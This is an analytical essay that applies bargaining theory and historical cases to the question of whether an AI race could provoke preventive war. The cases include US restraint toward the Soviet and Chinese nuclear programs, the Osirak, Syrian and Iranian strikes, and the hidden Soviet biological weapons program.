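The declining state attacks if fighting costs it less than 4 and holds back if it costs more. If war costs each state 2, each can expect 3 from fighting now, while a bargain that split the 10 evenly and permanently would give each of them 5. But in the next period the rising state could expect 7 from a war (90 percent of 10, minus 2), so it would abandon the bargain, and the declining state knows this.

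Whether a declining state attacks also depends on how fast its power falls. If its chance of winning fell only from 50 to 45 percent, it would wait even if fighting cost nothing, because the first payment would more than make up for its later losses. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows more generally that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. When power shifts more slowly, there is time for concessions.

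The threshold depends on who makes the offers. In Fearon's model the rising state makes them and demands as much as it can get. In Powell's version the declining state makes them, so it keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. With the same chances of winning, the declining state would attack only if the fighting destroyed less than about 24 percent of the prize. Real states both make offers, so the limit of 4 is probably too high.

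### Cheap sabotage and nuclear war

On this scale, a state might lose very little by hacking a training run, but in a nuclear war it would lose many times the value of everything in dispute. Under this model, states would probably be tempted by such sabotage but would avoid open war with a nuclear power.

Sabotage can escalate. Suppose a state would lose 0.5 from the sabotage itself and 100 from a nuclear war. With a 2 percent chance of escalation, its expected loss is 2.5, below the limit of 4. With a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is 5.5, and the state should hold back. Nobody can estimate such chances to within a few percentage points, so two competent governments could assess the same operation and reach opposite decisions.

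Sabotage is also worth less than the model assumes. In the model, the winner of a war keeps the prize permanently, but sabotage only delays a rival, and each new attack would risk escalation again.

Fearon mentions two things that would remove the reason to attack. The rising state could limit or give away some sources of its new strength, as states in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. An AI leader could do something similar by capping its own computing power. Or the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than give in, which would keep its bargaining position from weakening. Nuclear weapons that would survive any attack partly provide that commitment. A state that can still destroy its rival's cities does not have to accept whatever terms the rival offers, even if the rival has much better AI.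 The declining state's reason to attack therefore depends heavily on whether AI could disable nuclear forces.

### When nobody is sure the shift is coming

The states in these models know that power is about to shift, but governments watching an AI project would have to guess. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power result from military investments a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If they can't, a state may try to finish a weapon before they find out. Knowing this, its rivals may strike without conclusive evidence.

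Doubt about whether the shift will come changes the decision in the earlier example. Suppose the declining state keeps half the prize, worth 5, if the shift never comes, and gets only 1 if it does. It should attack only if its losses from fighting would be less than 4 times the probability of the shift.

| Estimated chance that the shift is coming | Highest cost at which attacking pays |
|---|---|
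| 100% | 4 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 1 |

Doubt about a future shift in power makes a war with heavy losses less attractive. *Peaceful Uncertainty*, a later modeling paper, reaches a similar conclusion. In its model, states estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems can still cause war, but that earlier models predicted too much of it. Doubt may not prevent an attack when the expected losses are small. A state that put the chance of a shift at 25 percent would still attack if its losses from attacking were less than 1. If its estimate was accurate, three out of four such attacks would be against a harmless rival.

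An AI project only partly fits Debs and Monteiro's case of hidden investment, because data centers are easier to see than new algorithms. An honest leader therefore has a reason to let others inspect its project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not abuse a decisive advantage. If they were already very confident that it would gain one and use it against them, reassurance would be hard and might need technical breakthroughs. If they were unsure, the paper argues, modest reassurance could keep their fear below the level at which they would attack. In the table, reducing their estimate of this risk from 50 to 25 percent would halve the cost they would bear.

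### Who would have a reason to strike

The declining state in an AI race could be the leader or a follower. A leader whose followers are catching up will lose its advantage. Its odds of winning are better if it fights now, which justifies accepting greater losses. If its chance of winning fell from 90 percent today to 50 percent next period, the limit in the example would rise from 4 to 8. Powell describes a related motive for attacking, which is that deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. This resembles the argument that one group must stop all later developers. If any of them might someday build a catastrophic AI, the leader has to guard against all of them indefinitely.

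Followers have the opposite fear, that the leader is about to pull so far ahead that they can never resist it. Intelligence recursion would be the clearest case because the shift in power could be both large and fast, the combination Powell identified as dangerous. A leader's slow loss of its advantage is less dangerous because followers a few months behind do not suddenly become able to win a war.

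The two motives can reinforce each other. Critch warned that followers would probably learn of a leader's plan to disable their chips. If they do, they no longer have to guess whether the shift would hurt them, and the 25 percent in the table rises towards 100. The leader then has to expect an attack on its own data centers, which gives it more reason to act early.

### Arguments that a race would lead to war

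Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make the most detailed case that such a war is a real danger. They assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments understand what is at stake, as people who want the United States to race for it do. They then ask what would follow.

A superintelligence could give the United States a lasting advantage over China and Russia only by undermining nuclear deterrence, so both would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. Neither would want a full nuclear exchange, but Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect a limited attack to stay limited, whether it used hacking, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. The United States would also want to avoid a nuclear war, so the rival would not be certain to suffer nuclear retaliation. If it could destroy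 enough American data centers or chip factories to erase the American lead, it might prefer that gamble to permanent weakness. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

They allow three ways in which a country could race without a serious risk of war:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the main reason for the race disappears.
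- It hides its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this unlikely to work, because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
- Its rivals think they might win. That requires a close race, which leaves nobody time to make the AI safe.

In their argument, spying can make an attack less likely. A rival that can steal the leader's models can keep up, so it has less reason to attack. If the leader's security is good enough to stop the theft, the rival may turn to force, and a project gathered in one secure place is an easier target.

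Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think states can avoid the race. They model it as a *trust dilemma*, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. The threshold is that low because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would be one half.

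*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory directly to superintelligence and also concludes that the risk of war is significant, mainly because of the commitment problem. The weakness of all these arguments is that they describe what governments would do if they believed in superintelligence as firmly as the writers do.

### Arguments that leaders would hold back

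In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash focus on leaders' beliefs about AGI. According to *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025), they find that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last.

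In late 2026, few governments seem to hold all of these beliefs. Leaders who expect whoever loses the race to catch up, for instance, have little reason to start a war to avoid losing. Delaney, who expects China to stay close behind the United States, also notes that more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models can scale to superintelligence. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025), Burdette and three RAND colleagues, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, also consider such a war unlikely. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes expert opinion on the risk as widely split, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang near the top of the range and Burdette's work near the bottom.

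*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives more reasons for doubt. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and little concrete evidence about it, so they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. The paper also argues that it is hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. A training run kills nobody, and a government that bombed a data center would struggle to explain why to its own public.

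Leaders' disbelief that AI will transform the balance of power is an unreliable protection against an attack, since an intelligence recursion could change their minds quickly. According to the same paper, disbelief may also lead states to underestimate the danger of an AI that escapes control. As Clark points out, this leaves people who advise governments in an awkward position, because convincing leaders of AI's importance may make them take safety more seriously but also make them more willing to attack.

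On present evidence, a deliberate war between the United States and China to stop an AI project seems unlikely, because it would require several strong beliefs that their leaders do not appear to hold. It is easier to imagine covert sabotage that escalates, or a fight that starts over something else, such as Taiwan, where the chip factories raise the stakes.

### Why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union

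The United States had a shrinking lead in nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1954. It was the only country that had them until August 1949, and the Soviet Union was widely expected to get them. The historian Gentile describes preventive war as a widespread idea in American military planning after 1945, though planners often meant a strike on an enemy that appeared ready to attack, which is closer to a preemptive attack. Striking first offended a strong American ideal, so leaders who favored it tended to speak about it cryptically.

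In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, publicly suggested that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace, and the administration disowned the speech within days. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* shows how seriously officials took the shrinking American nuclear lead between 1949 and 1954. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the option of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real threat. President Eisenhower, who had wondered privately whether waiting was fair to future generations, rejected the option, and by the end of the year official policy ruled out preventive war.

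The military reason for restraint was that an attack would probably not have worked. According to the historian Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. Soviet troops could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68, the strategy paper that Paul Nitze's team at the State Department wrote in early 1950, made the same point and added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. It did so even though Nitze, according to *America's Cold Warrior*, thought the prospect of war had become "considerably greater" over the preceding months.

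In terms of the worked example, war would have done the Americans great harm and had little chance of securing the prize for good. Waiting turned out better than many of them feared, since the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, but it was still dangerous. Each side built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, and President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. A nuclear-armed Soviet Union was a grave threat, as some argued in 1950, but a preventive war would still have been a terrible mistake.

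### Why the United States did not attack China

China's nuclear program was an easier target in the early 1960s because China had no nuclear weapons yet and its alliance with the Soviet Union was falling apart. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified documents. Kennedy and his top advisers considered bombing the Chinese facilities or sending in covert paramilitary teams (findings summarized in National Security Archive 2001). Kennedy's aides and CIA officials also discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about China's program. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians disagree about whether Kennedy had joint military action in mind.

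A State Department study of October 1963 argued that a Chinese bomb would shift the balance of power only slightly. The bomb would help deter attacks on China's own territory, but the United States would remain so much stronger that even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry". The study predicted that China would continue its border conflicts and support for revolutions much as before, and concluded that American policy needed no change. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) reports that Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably. The article's title overstates the study's influence, since officials also worried about the political cost of an unprovoked attack and doubted that it would do more than delay the program. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against attacking alone, and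 China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

China then behaved roughly as the study had predicted. It did not use its weapons, kept a fairly small arsenal for decades, and received President Nixon in 1972. But restraint also had drawbacks. China's bomb gave India a strong reason to build its own, and India's bomb then gave Pakistan a strong reason to do the same. China's recent nuclear buildup has also made some American analysts doubt its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

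Both cases suggest that a nuclear-armed leader may let a feared follower catch up, even when some of its own officials want to strike. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence. The 1963 study could reassure Rusk because analysts were already familiar with nuclear weapons and could work out what a few Chinese bombs would change. No one can yet make a comparable estimate for a rival's superintelligence, and some people closest to the technology expect the change to be enormous. The cases also provide little evidence about how a follower would treat a leader on the verge of a decisive advantage, because neither the Soviet Union in the 1940s nor China in the 1960s had a realistic way to destroy the American program.

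After border clashes with China in 1969, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react. The US government made clear that it opposed an attack, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

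## What attacks on nuclear programs led to

Since 1980, several governments have attacked nuclear programs in countries that had no nuclear weapons. These attacks are the closest evidence of what happens when one state uses force to stop another from developing a dangerous technology.

| Attack | Did it lead to war? | What became of the program |
|---|---|---|
| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | No | It went into hiding and grew |
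| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, 2007 | No | It stopped, as far as anyone knows |
| The Stuxnet computer worm wrecks Iranian centrifuges, around 2009 to 2010 | No | It slowed briefly, then expanded |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iran, June 2025 | Twelve days of fighting, then a much larger war from February 2026 | Its known enrichment plants are in ruins, but nobody outside Iran can locate its uranium |

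### Osirak

Iraq agreed in 1975 to buy two research reactors from France, together known as Osirak. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) reports that Saddam Hussein, then vice president, publicly called the purchase a step towards an Arab atomic weapon. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions at a French plant, damaging the reactor cores before France could ship them. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the larger reactor, which had not yet started running, in a raid that lasted less than two minutes. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back.

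Many American officials later credited the raid with preventing Saddam from getting nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Whether they were right depends on how quickly the reactor could have made plutonium, and estimates varied widely. The table shows how long the reactor would have taken at each estimated rate to make 5 kilograms, roughly what the most sophisticated small bomb needs. Iraqi engineers might have needed more.

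| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA (1983) | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq (1979) | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, who defends the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Even the slower rates assume that Iraq could have made the plutonium without anyone stopping it. Reiter thinks this very unlikely. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have stopped sending.

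After the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, and put him to work on a secret bomb program. Reiter says the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm the reactor was in ruins while the weapons work went on elsewhere. The KGB taught the Iraqis how to disperse and disguise industrial plants. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge (a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas) and plans for a thousand more. The former weapons inspector David Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough uranium for two bombs by 1995.

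*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid on Osirak set off a new covert weapons program but also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* says that, in her account, Iraq's nuclear program was drifting before the raid, with little consistent political drive behind it.

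She and Reiter both think the raid backfired, but they disagree about Iraq's weapons effort before it. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, and he thinks it is an overstatement to say that the weapons program began only after the raid. If he is right about that order, some of the program's later growth would probably have happened without the raid. Some of his evidence comes from Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability other insiders have attacked.

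Tamsett makes the best case that the raid delayed Iraq's program. Without Osirak, Iraq had to give up on plutonium and try to enrich uranium, which brought supply and engineering problems it never overcame. Reiter replies that inspectors would have blocked the plutonium route anyway, and that by 1991 Iraq still had not solved the separate problems of designing a working weapon. The former American official Kenneth Pollack defends the raid on the grounds that a modest delay was enough, because the Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the program for good. The delay did turn out to be enough, but Israel was lucky, since nobody in 1981 could have known that Saddam would invade Kuwait nine years later and lose.

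A successful raid can fail to delay a nuclear program. Suppose a bomb takes 10 units of work, and a program has done 4 of them and completes one more each year. Left alone, it finishes in 6 years. A raid that destroys 3 units leaves 9 to do, which takes 9 years at the old pace, a delay of 3 years. If the government reacts by raising the pace to 1.5 units a year, the program still finishes in 6 years, and at any faster pace it finishes earlier. Iraq's pace certainly did not rise in proportion to its staff, since it still had no bomb after ten years, so the raid on Iraq could have either delayed or hastened a bomb. The loss of visibility is much less disputable. Foreign technicians were on the site every day before the raid, and afterward outsiders had no view of the program that mattered.

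### Syria

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor that Syria had been secretly building with North Korean help at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert. Syria did not retaliate. It denied that the building was a reactor, cleared away the ruins and put up a new structure on the site. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, visited once in 2008 and found traces of uranium. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. There is no public evidence that Syria ever tried to build another.

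Israel's 2007 bombing of a Syrian reactor is the clearest success in the record, but much of that success came from circumstances that are hard to reproduce. Syria had put most of its effort into one building and relied on one foreign supplier. Neither government admitted what had happened, and Israel said nothing officially until 2018, so President Assad could let the attack pass without looking weak at home. After civil war broke out in 2011, Syria was in no position to start again. No one can tell how much of its later restraint was due to the bombing.

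### Sabotage in Iran

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, roughly a tenth of the machines there. The attack did not lead to war, and Iran replaced the centrifuges within months and later installed many more.

In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Most observers attributed it to Israel. Iran responded by restricting inspectors further and, within days, starting to enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. The sabotage therefore also gave Iran an occasion to move closer to a bomb.

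Both attacks support the view that covert sabotage is much less likely than bombing to start a war, but also the objection that it only delays a nuclear program. In Iran's case even the delay was partial, because the attack did not affect uranium that Iran had already enriched.

### The strikes on Iran, 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined and hit the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israel throughout the war and at an American air base in Qatar near the end. A ceasefire followed after twelve days of fighting.

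Estimates of the damage conflicted from the start. American officials said the strikes had set Iran's program back by about two years. A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months. Israeli intelligence judged that the sites were damaged but that the program had survived. Iranian officials first called the damage superficial and later admitted it was serious. These estimates partly measure different things, since the time Iran would need to rebuild its plants differs from the time it would need to make a bomb from uranium it already has, perhaps at a small hidden site.

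Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes on Iran destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating. IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that there was no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026).

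Iran's enriched uranium is the greater worry. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. Inspectors should check such material every month but have been unable to verify it since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In March 2026 Grossi said he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*. By November he was telling reporters that the agency did not know where Iran's nuclear material was or what had happened to it.

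The attack also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, which the visit might have revealed.

The second war was much larger. On 28 February 2026, during negotiations over the nuclear program, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran sent missiles and drones against Israel, American bases and several Gulf states, and largely blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The war has killed thousands of people. Fighting resumed in July despite a ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June. JNS's *IAEA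 chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that in mid-November American aircraft were still hitting Iranian launch sites while Gulf states shot down incoming drones.

That war was only partly a result of the effort to stop Iran's nuclear program. The American government gave several other reasons for it, including regime change and the killing of protesters in Iran. But the 2025 strikes clearly did not end the nuclear danger as intended, since it was again among the reasons for attacking eight months later.

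### What inspectors can see now

Iran has let no inspector into a bombed site since June 2025. Reports differ on which other sites inspectors have visited. The Associated Press says Bushehr, a nuclear power station that runs on Russian fuel, is the only site they have visited since then, most recently in September 2026. Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026) reported that month that almost no inspections had taken place for six months, which suggests there were some before the 2026 war.

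The interim deal of June 2026 was supposed to bring inspectors back. Grossi indicated that they would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said the visits would happen only after a final agreement, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while President Trump was threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling at the IAEA board. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that blaming Iran for the lapse in monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster.

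Whatever its reasons for refusing inspections, Iran has an obvious interest in hiding what is left. But one of its complaints would be reasonable from any country in its position. A deputy foreign minister said that the request to inspect the damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well the American weapons had worked (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* (2026)). After an attack, the attacker can use an honest inspection report to assess the damage and choose what to bomb next. Iraq, too, kept inspectors out for several months after Iranian aircraft bombed Osirak in 1980, saying that the plant was unsafe.

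### When states attack, and what the statistics can show

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps examined every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found this was more likely when the two countries had fought each other before, when the country with the program was highly autocratic, or when the two had sharply different foreign policy interests. All three conditions applied to Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria and the later attacks on Iran.

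Attacks are rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. States often consider attacking but decide against it. In the 1990s General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, warned that if the United States bombed North Korea's nuclear facilities, as Israel had bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the North would invade the South. The United States negotiated instead, and North Korea eventually built a bomb.

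*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines whether bombing nuclear facilities affects proliferation. Any average effect is shaky because the cases are few and closely connected. Most of the attacks targeted Iraq or Iran, often during a war already under way. The countries attacked also differ from the rest. If attackers choose the programs they fear most, those programs would have been more likely than others to succeed without an attack, so a comparison with countries left alone will make attacks look less effective than they are. Attackers may instead choose easy targets, such as a single reactor in a desert, in which case the comparison will make attacks look more effective than they would be against a difficult target.

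*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from International Security, says that a limited attack may halt a program for a while, but that a state with advanced nuclear abilities may respond in ways that increase the danger, and that the attacker may feel safer than it is. The cases above fit this fairly well. Syria had a foreign-designed reactor and little else, and it stopped. Iraq had hundreds of trained scientists, and it started again in secret. Iran could build its own centrifuges, and it replaced what it lost to sabotage. A country's remaining ability to rebuild seems to matter more than what the attack destroyed.

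### Programs that ended without an attack

South Korea began a secret weapons program in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. It arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the financing of South Korea's nuclear power stations and its security relationship with the United States. South Korea cancelled the plant in January 1976, but some research went on for a few more years. It has never built a bomb, though in 2004 it admitted that its scientists had carried out small undeclared experiments with plutonium in 1982 and uranium in 2000.

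The United States had to pressure Taiwan more than once to end its nuclear weapons program, which began after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In the late 1970s the United States made Taiwan shut down its plutonium research, but the work resumed in the 1980s. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was passing information to the CIA, and in January 1988 he left for the United States. American officials then insisted that Taiwan close its largest research reactor and dismantle its plutonium facilities, and it did.

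In both cases pressure stopped a program without military force, and the government that gave in did not become an enemy. But both countries relied on the United States for protection and nuclear fuel, which gave Washington great leverage. The method fails without that dependence, or when the stronger country wants something else more. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear program in 1979, but resumed it on a large scale after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable ally, and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

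Iran has been subject to both negotiated limits and attacks. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted close inspection and tight limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. Supporters of the withdrawal point out that several of the limits would have expired anyway. Still, inspectors knew far more about Iran's uranium in 2017 than they do now, after two bombing campaigns.

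### What carries over to AI

Large AI data centers are harder to hide underground than the enrichment halls that Iran put inside a mountain. They also depend on a fragile supply chain. France could have ended plutonium production at Osirak by withholding fuel, and it declined to rebuild the reactor after the raid. Very few companies could replace the AI chips that Taiwan makes. A country that lost its chips and could not buy more would be closer to Syria's position than to Iraq's. South Korea's experience also suggests that countries that rely on the United States for chips and protection would often give in to pressure, although China would not be one of them.

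AI programs differ from nuclear programs in what survives an attack. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium has been hard to track even though it is heavy, radioactive and impossible to duplicate. A trained AI model is a file, and once its developer has copied it to several places, destroying the data center that produced it removes very little, though the owner would still need chips to run it at scale. An attack therefore has to come before training ends. Better algorithms also let a country do more each year with any chips it has hidden, whereas a bomb still takes several kilograms of plutonium, as it did in 1981.

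AI also advances much faster than nuclear programs do. The American and Israeli strikes may have delayed Iran by a few months or by two years, a difference that matters a great deal to Israel but would not transform the global balance of power. In AI, where the followers are months behind the leader, even the shorter delay could change who is in front. That makes sabotage more tempting than it was with reactors. But an attack on one developer would also put another in the lead, a problem Israel did not have at Osirak. The aftermath would be more dangerous too. The IAEA has lacked a clear view of Iran's nuclear material for almost eighteen months and says the matter is urgent. If an attack on a data center led its owner to shut out inspectors for that long, the owner could train several generations of models before inspectors returned.

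Iraq, Syria and Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet the fighting with Iran still disrupted the world economy. The United States and China, the two countries closest to superintelligence, both have nuclear weapons, so the most relevant precedent for a possible strike on either is the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed towards China in the 1960s. The attacks on weaker states are a better guide to what might happen to a smaller country that refused to join an agreement, though only the attack on Syria ended as an attacker would hope.

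## What the Soviet biological weapons program shows about bans

Iraq moved its nuclear work into hiding after an air raid, but the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons program without being attacked. It kept the program secret for nearly two decades after signing a treaty that banned it. If a ban on AI development had the same result, the danger would continue, but outsiders could no longer see it.

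Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, and Raymond Zilinskas, a microbiologist, who published a history of it in 2012. They interviewed former weapons scientists and studied some documents from the Soviet leadership. The military archives are still closed, and none of the scientists they interviewed had taken part in the leaders' decisions, so any account of the leaders' motives is partly inference.

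### A ban and an expansion

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969. Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two countries removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention prohibits countries from developing, making, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

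At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons program. Soviet scientists had been working on these weapons since 1928, using germs found in nature and selecting the most dangerous strains. The expansion added genetic engineering, for instance to make plague bacteria resistant to common antibiotics.

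A secret 1971 order called for a new organization, Biopreparat, which existed by 1973. It posed as a civilian drug enterprise, but according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, it reported to the 15th Directorate of the General Staff, the military department in charge of biological weapons. Its institutes included one at Obolensk working on plague and one at Koltsovo working on smallpox.

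Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities run by Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus a test site on Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the 2012 history, the program involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff. At least seven or eight reserve plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of germs within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States.

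By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 biological agents and the means of delivering them, but the strains in its stockpiles were still genetically unmodified. Its bombers could spray germs or drop them in small bombs, and could reach Europe, China and Alaska, but not the rest of the United States. But Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, claims in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that the program prepared anthrax for intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. Alibek knew Biopreparat well, but Zilinskas says that even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level military decisions.

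### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten contaminated meat. American agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory in the city.

Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city, in line with the wind just before the outbreak. Livestock had died farther along the same line, and bad meat would not explain why the cases followed the wind.

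The leak happened because workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody had replaced it, so the machines blew out spores for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths. *Syndromic Surveillance for Influenzalike Illness in Ambulatory Care Setting* counts 77 confirmed cases of inhaled anthrax and 68 deaths over 43 days. It also reports that the vent may have released as little as a few milligrams of spores. Witnesses put the toll at about 105. Nobody can settle the number, because the KGB, the Soviet security service, reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

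The 43 days matter because some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics taken in the meantime can prevent the disease. The authorities did distribute antibiotics and vaccine in the city that April. But if they had been honest about the cause, doctors would have known at once which neighborhoods and workplaces were in danger. Instead, the authorities blamed meat, which led doctors to the wrong people.

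The false account also protected the program. Meselson himself had found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s, and other governments made no concerted response. The army closed the production plant and moved its work to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, where no outsider could ask whether the new plant had better filters. Leitenberg reports that military officials habitually lied to the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, so even the Soviet leaders could not judge the program properly.

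The Soviet Union had been hiding its biological weapons work long before the Convention. In 1938 a Soviet marshal said publicly that the country was "fully prepared" to use germ weapons if attacked with them, and his superiors considered the remark a gross indiscretion. There had also been earlier accidents. In 1937 a scientist at the army's biological institute caught plague during an experiment and traveled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped during an open-air test on Vozrozhdeniye Island and infected a scientist on a passing research ship, who carried it home to the port of Aralsk. Zilinskas dates this outbreak to 1972 and says five people died, but other accounts give 1971 and fewer deaths.

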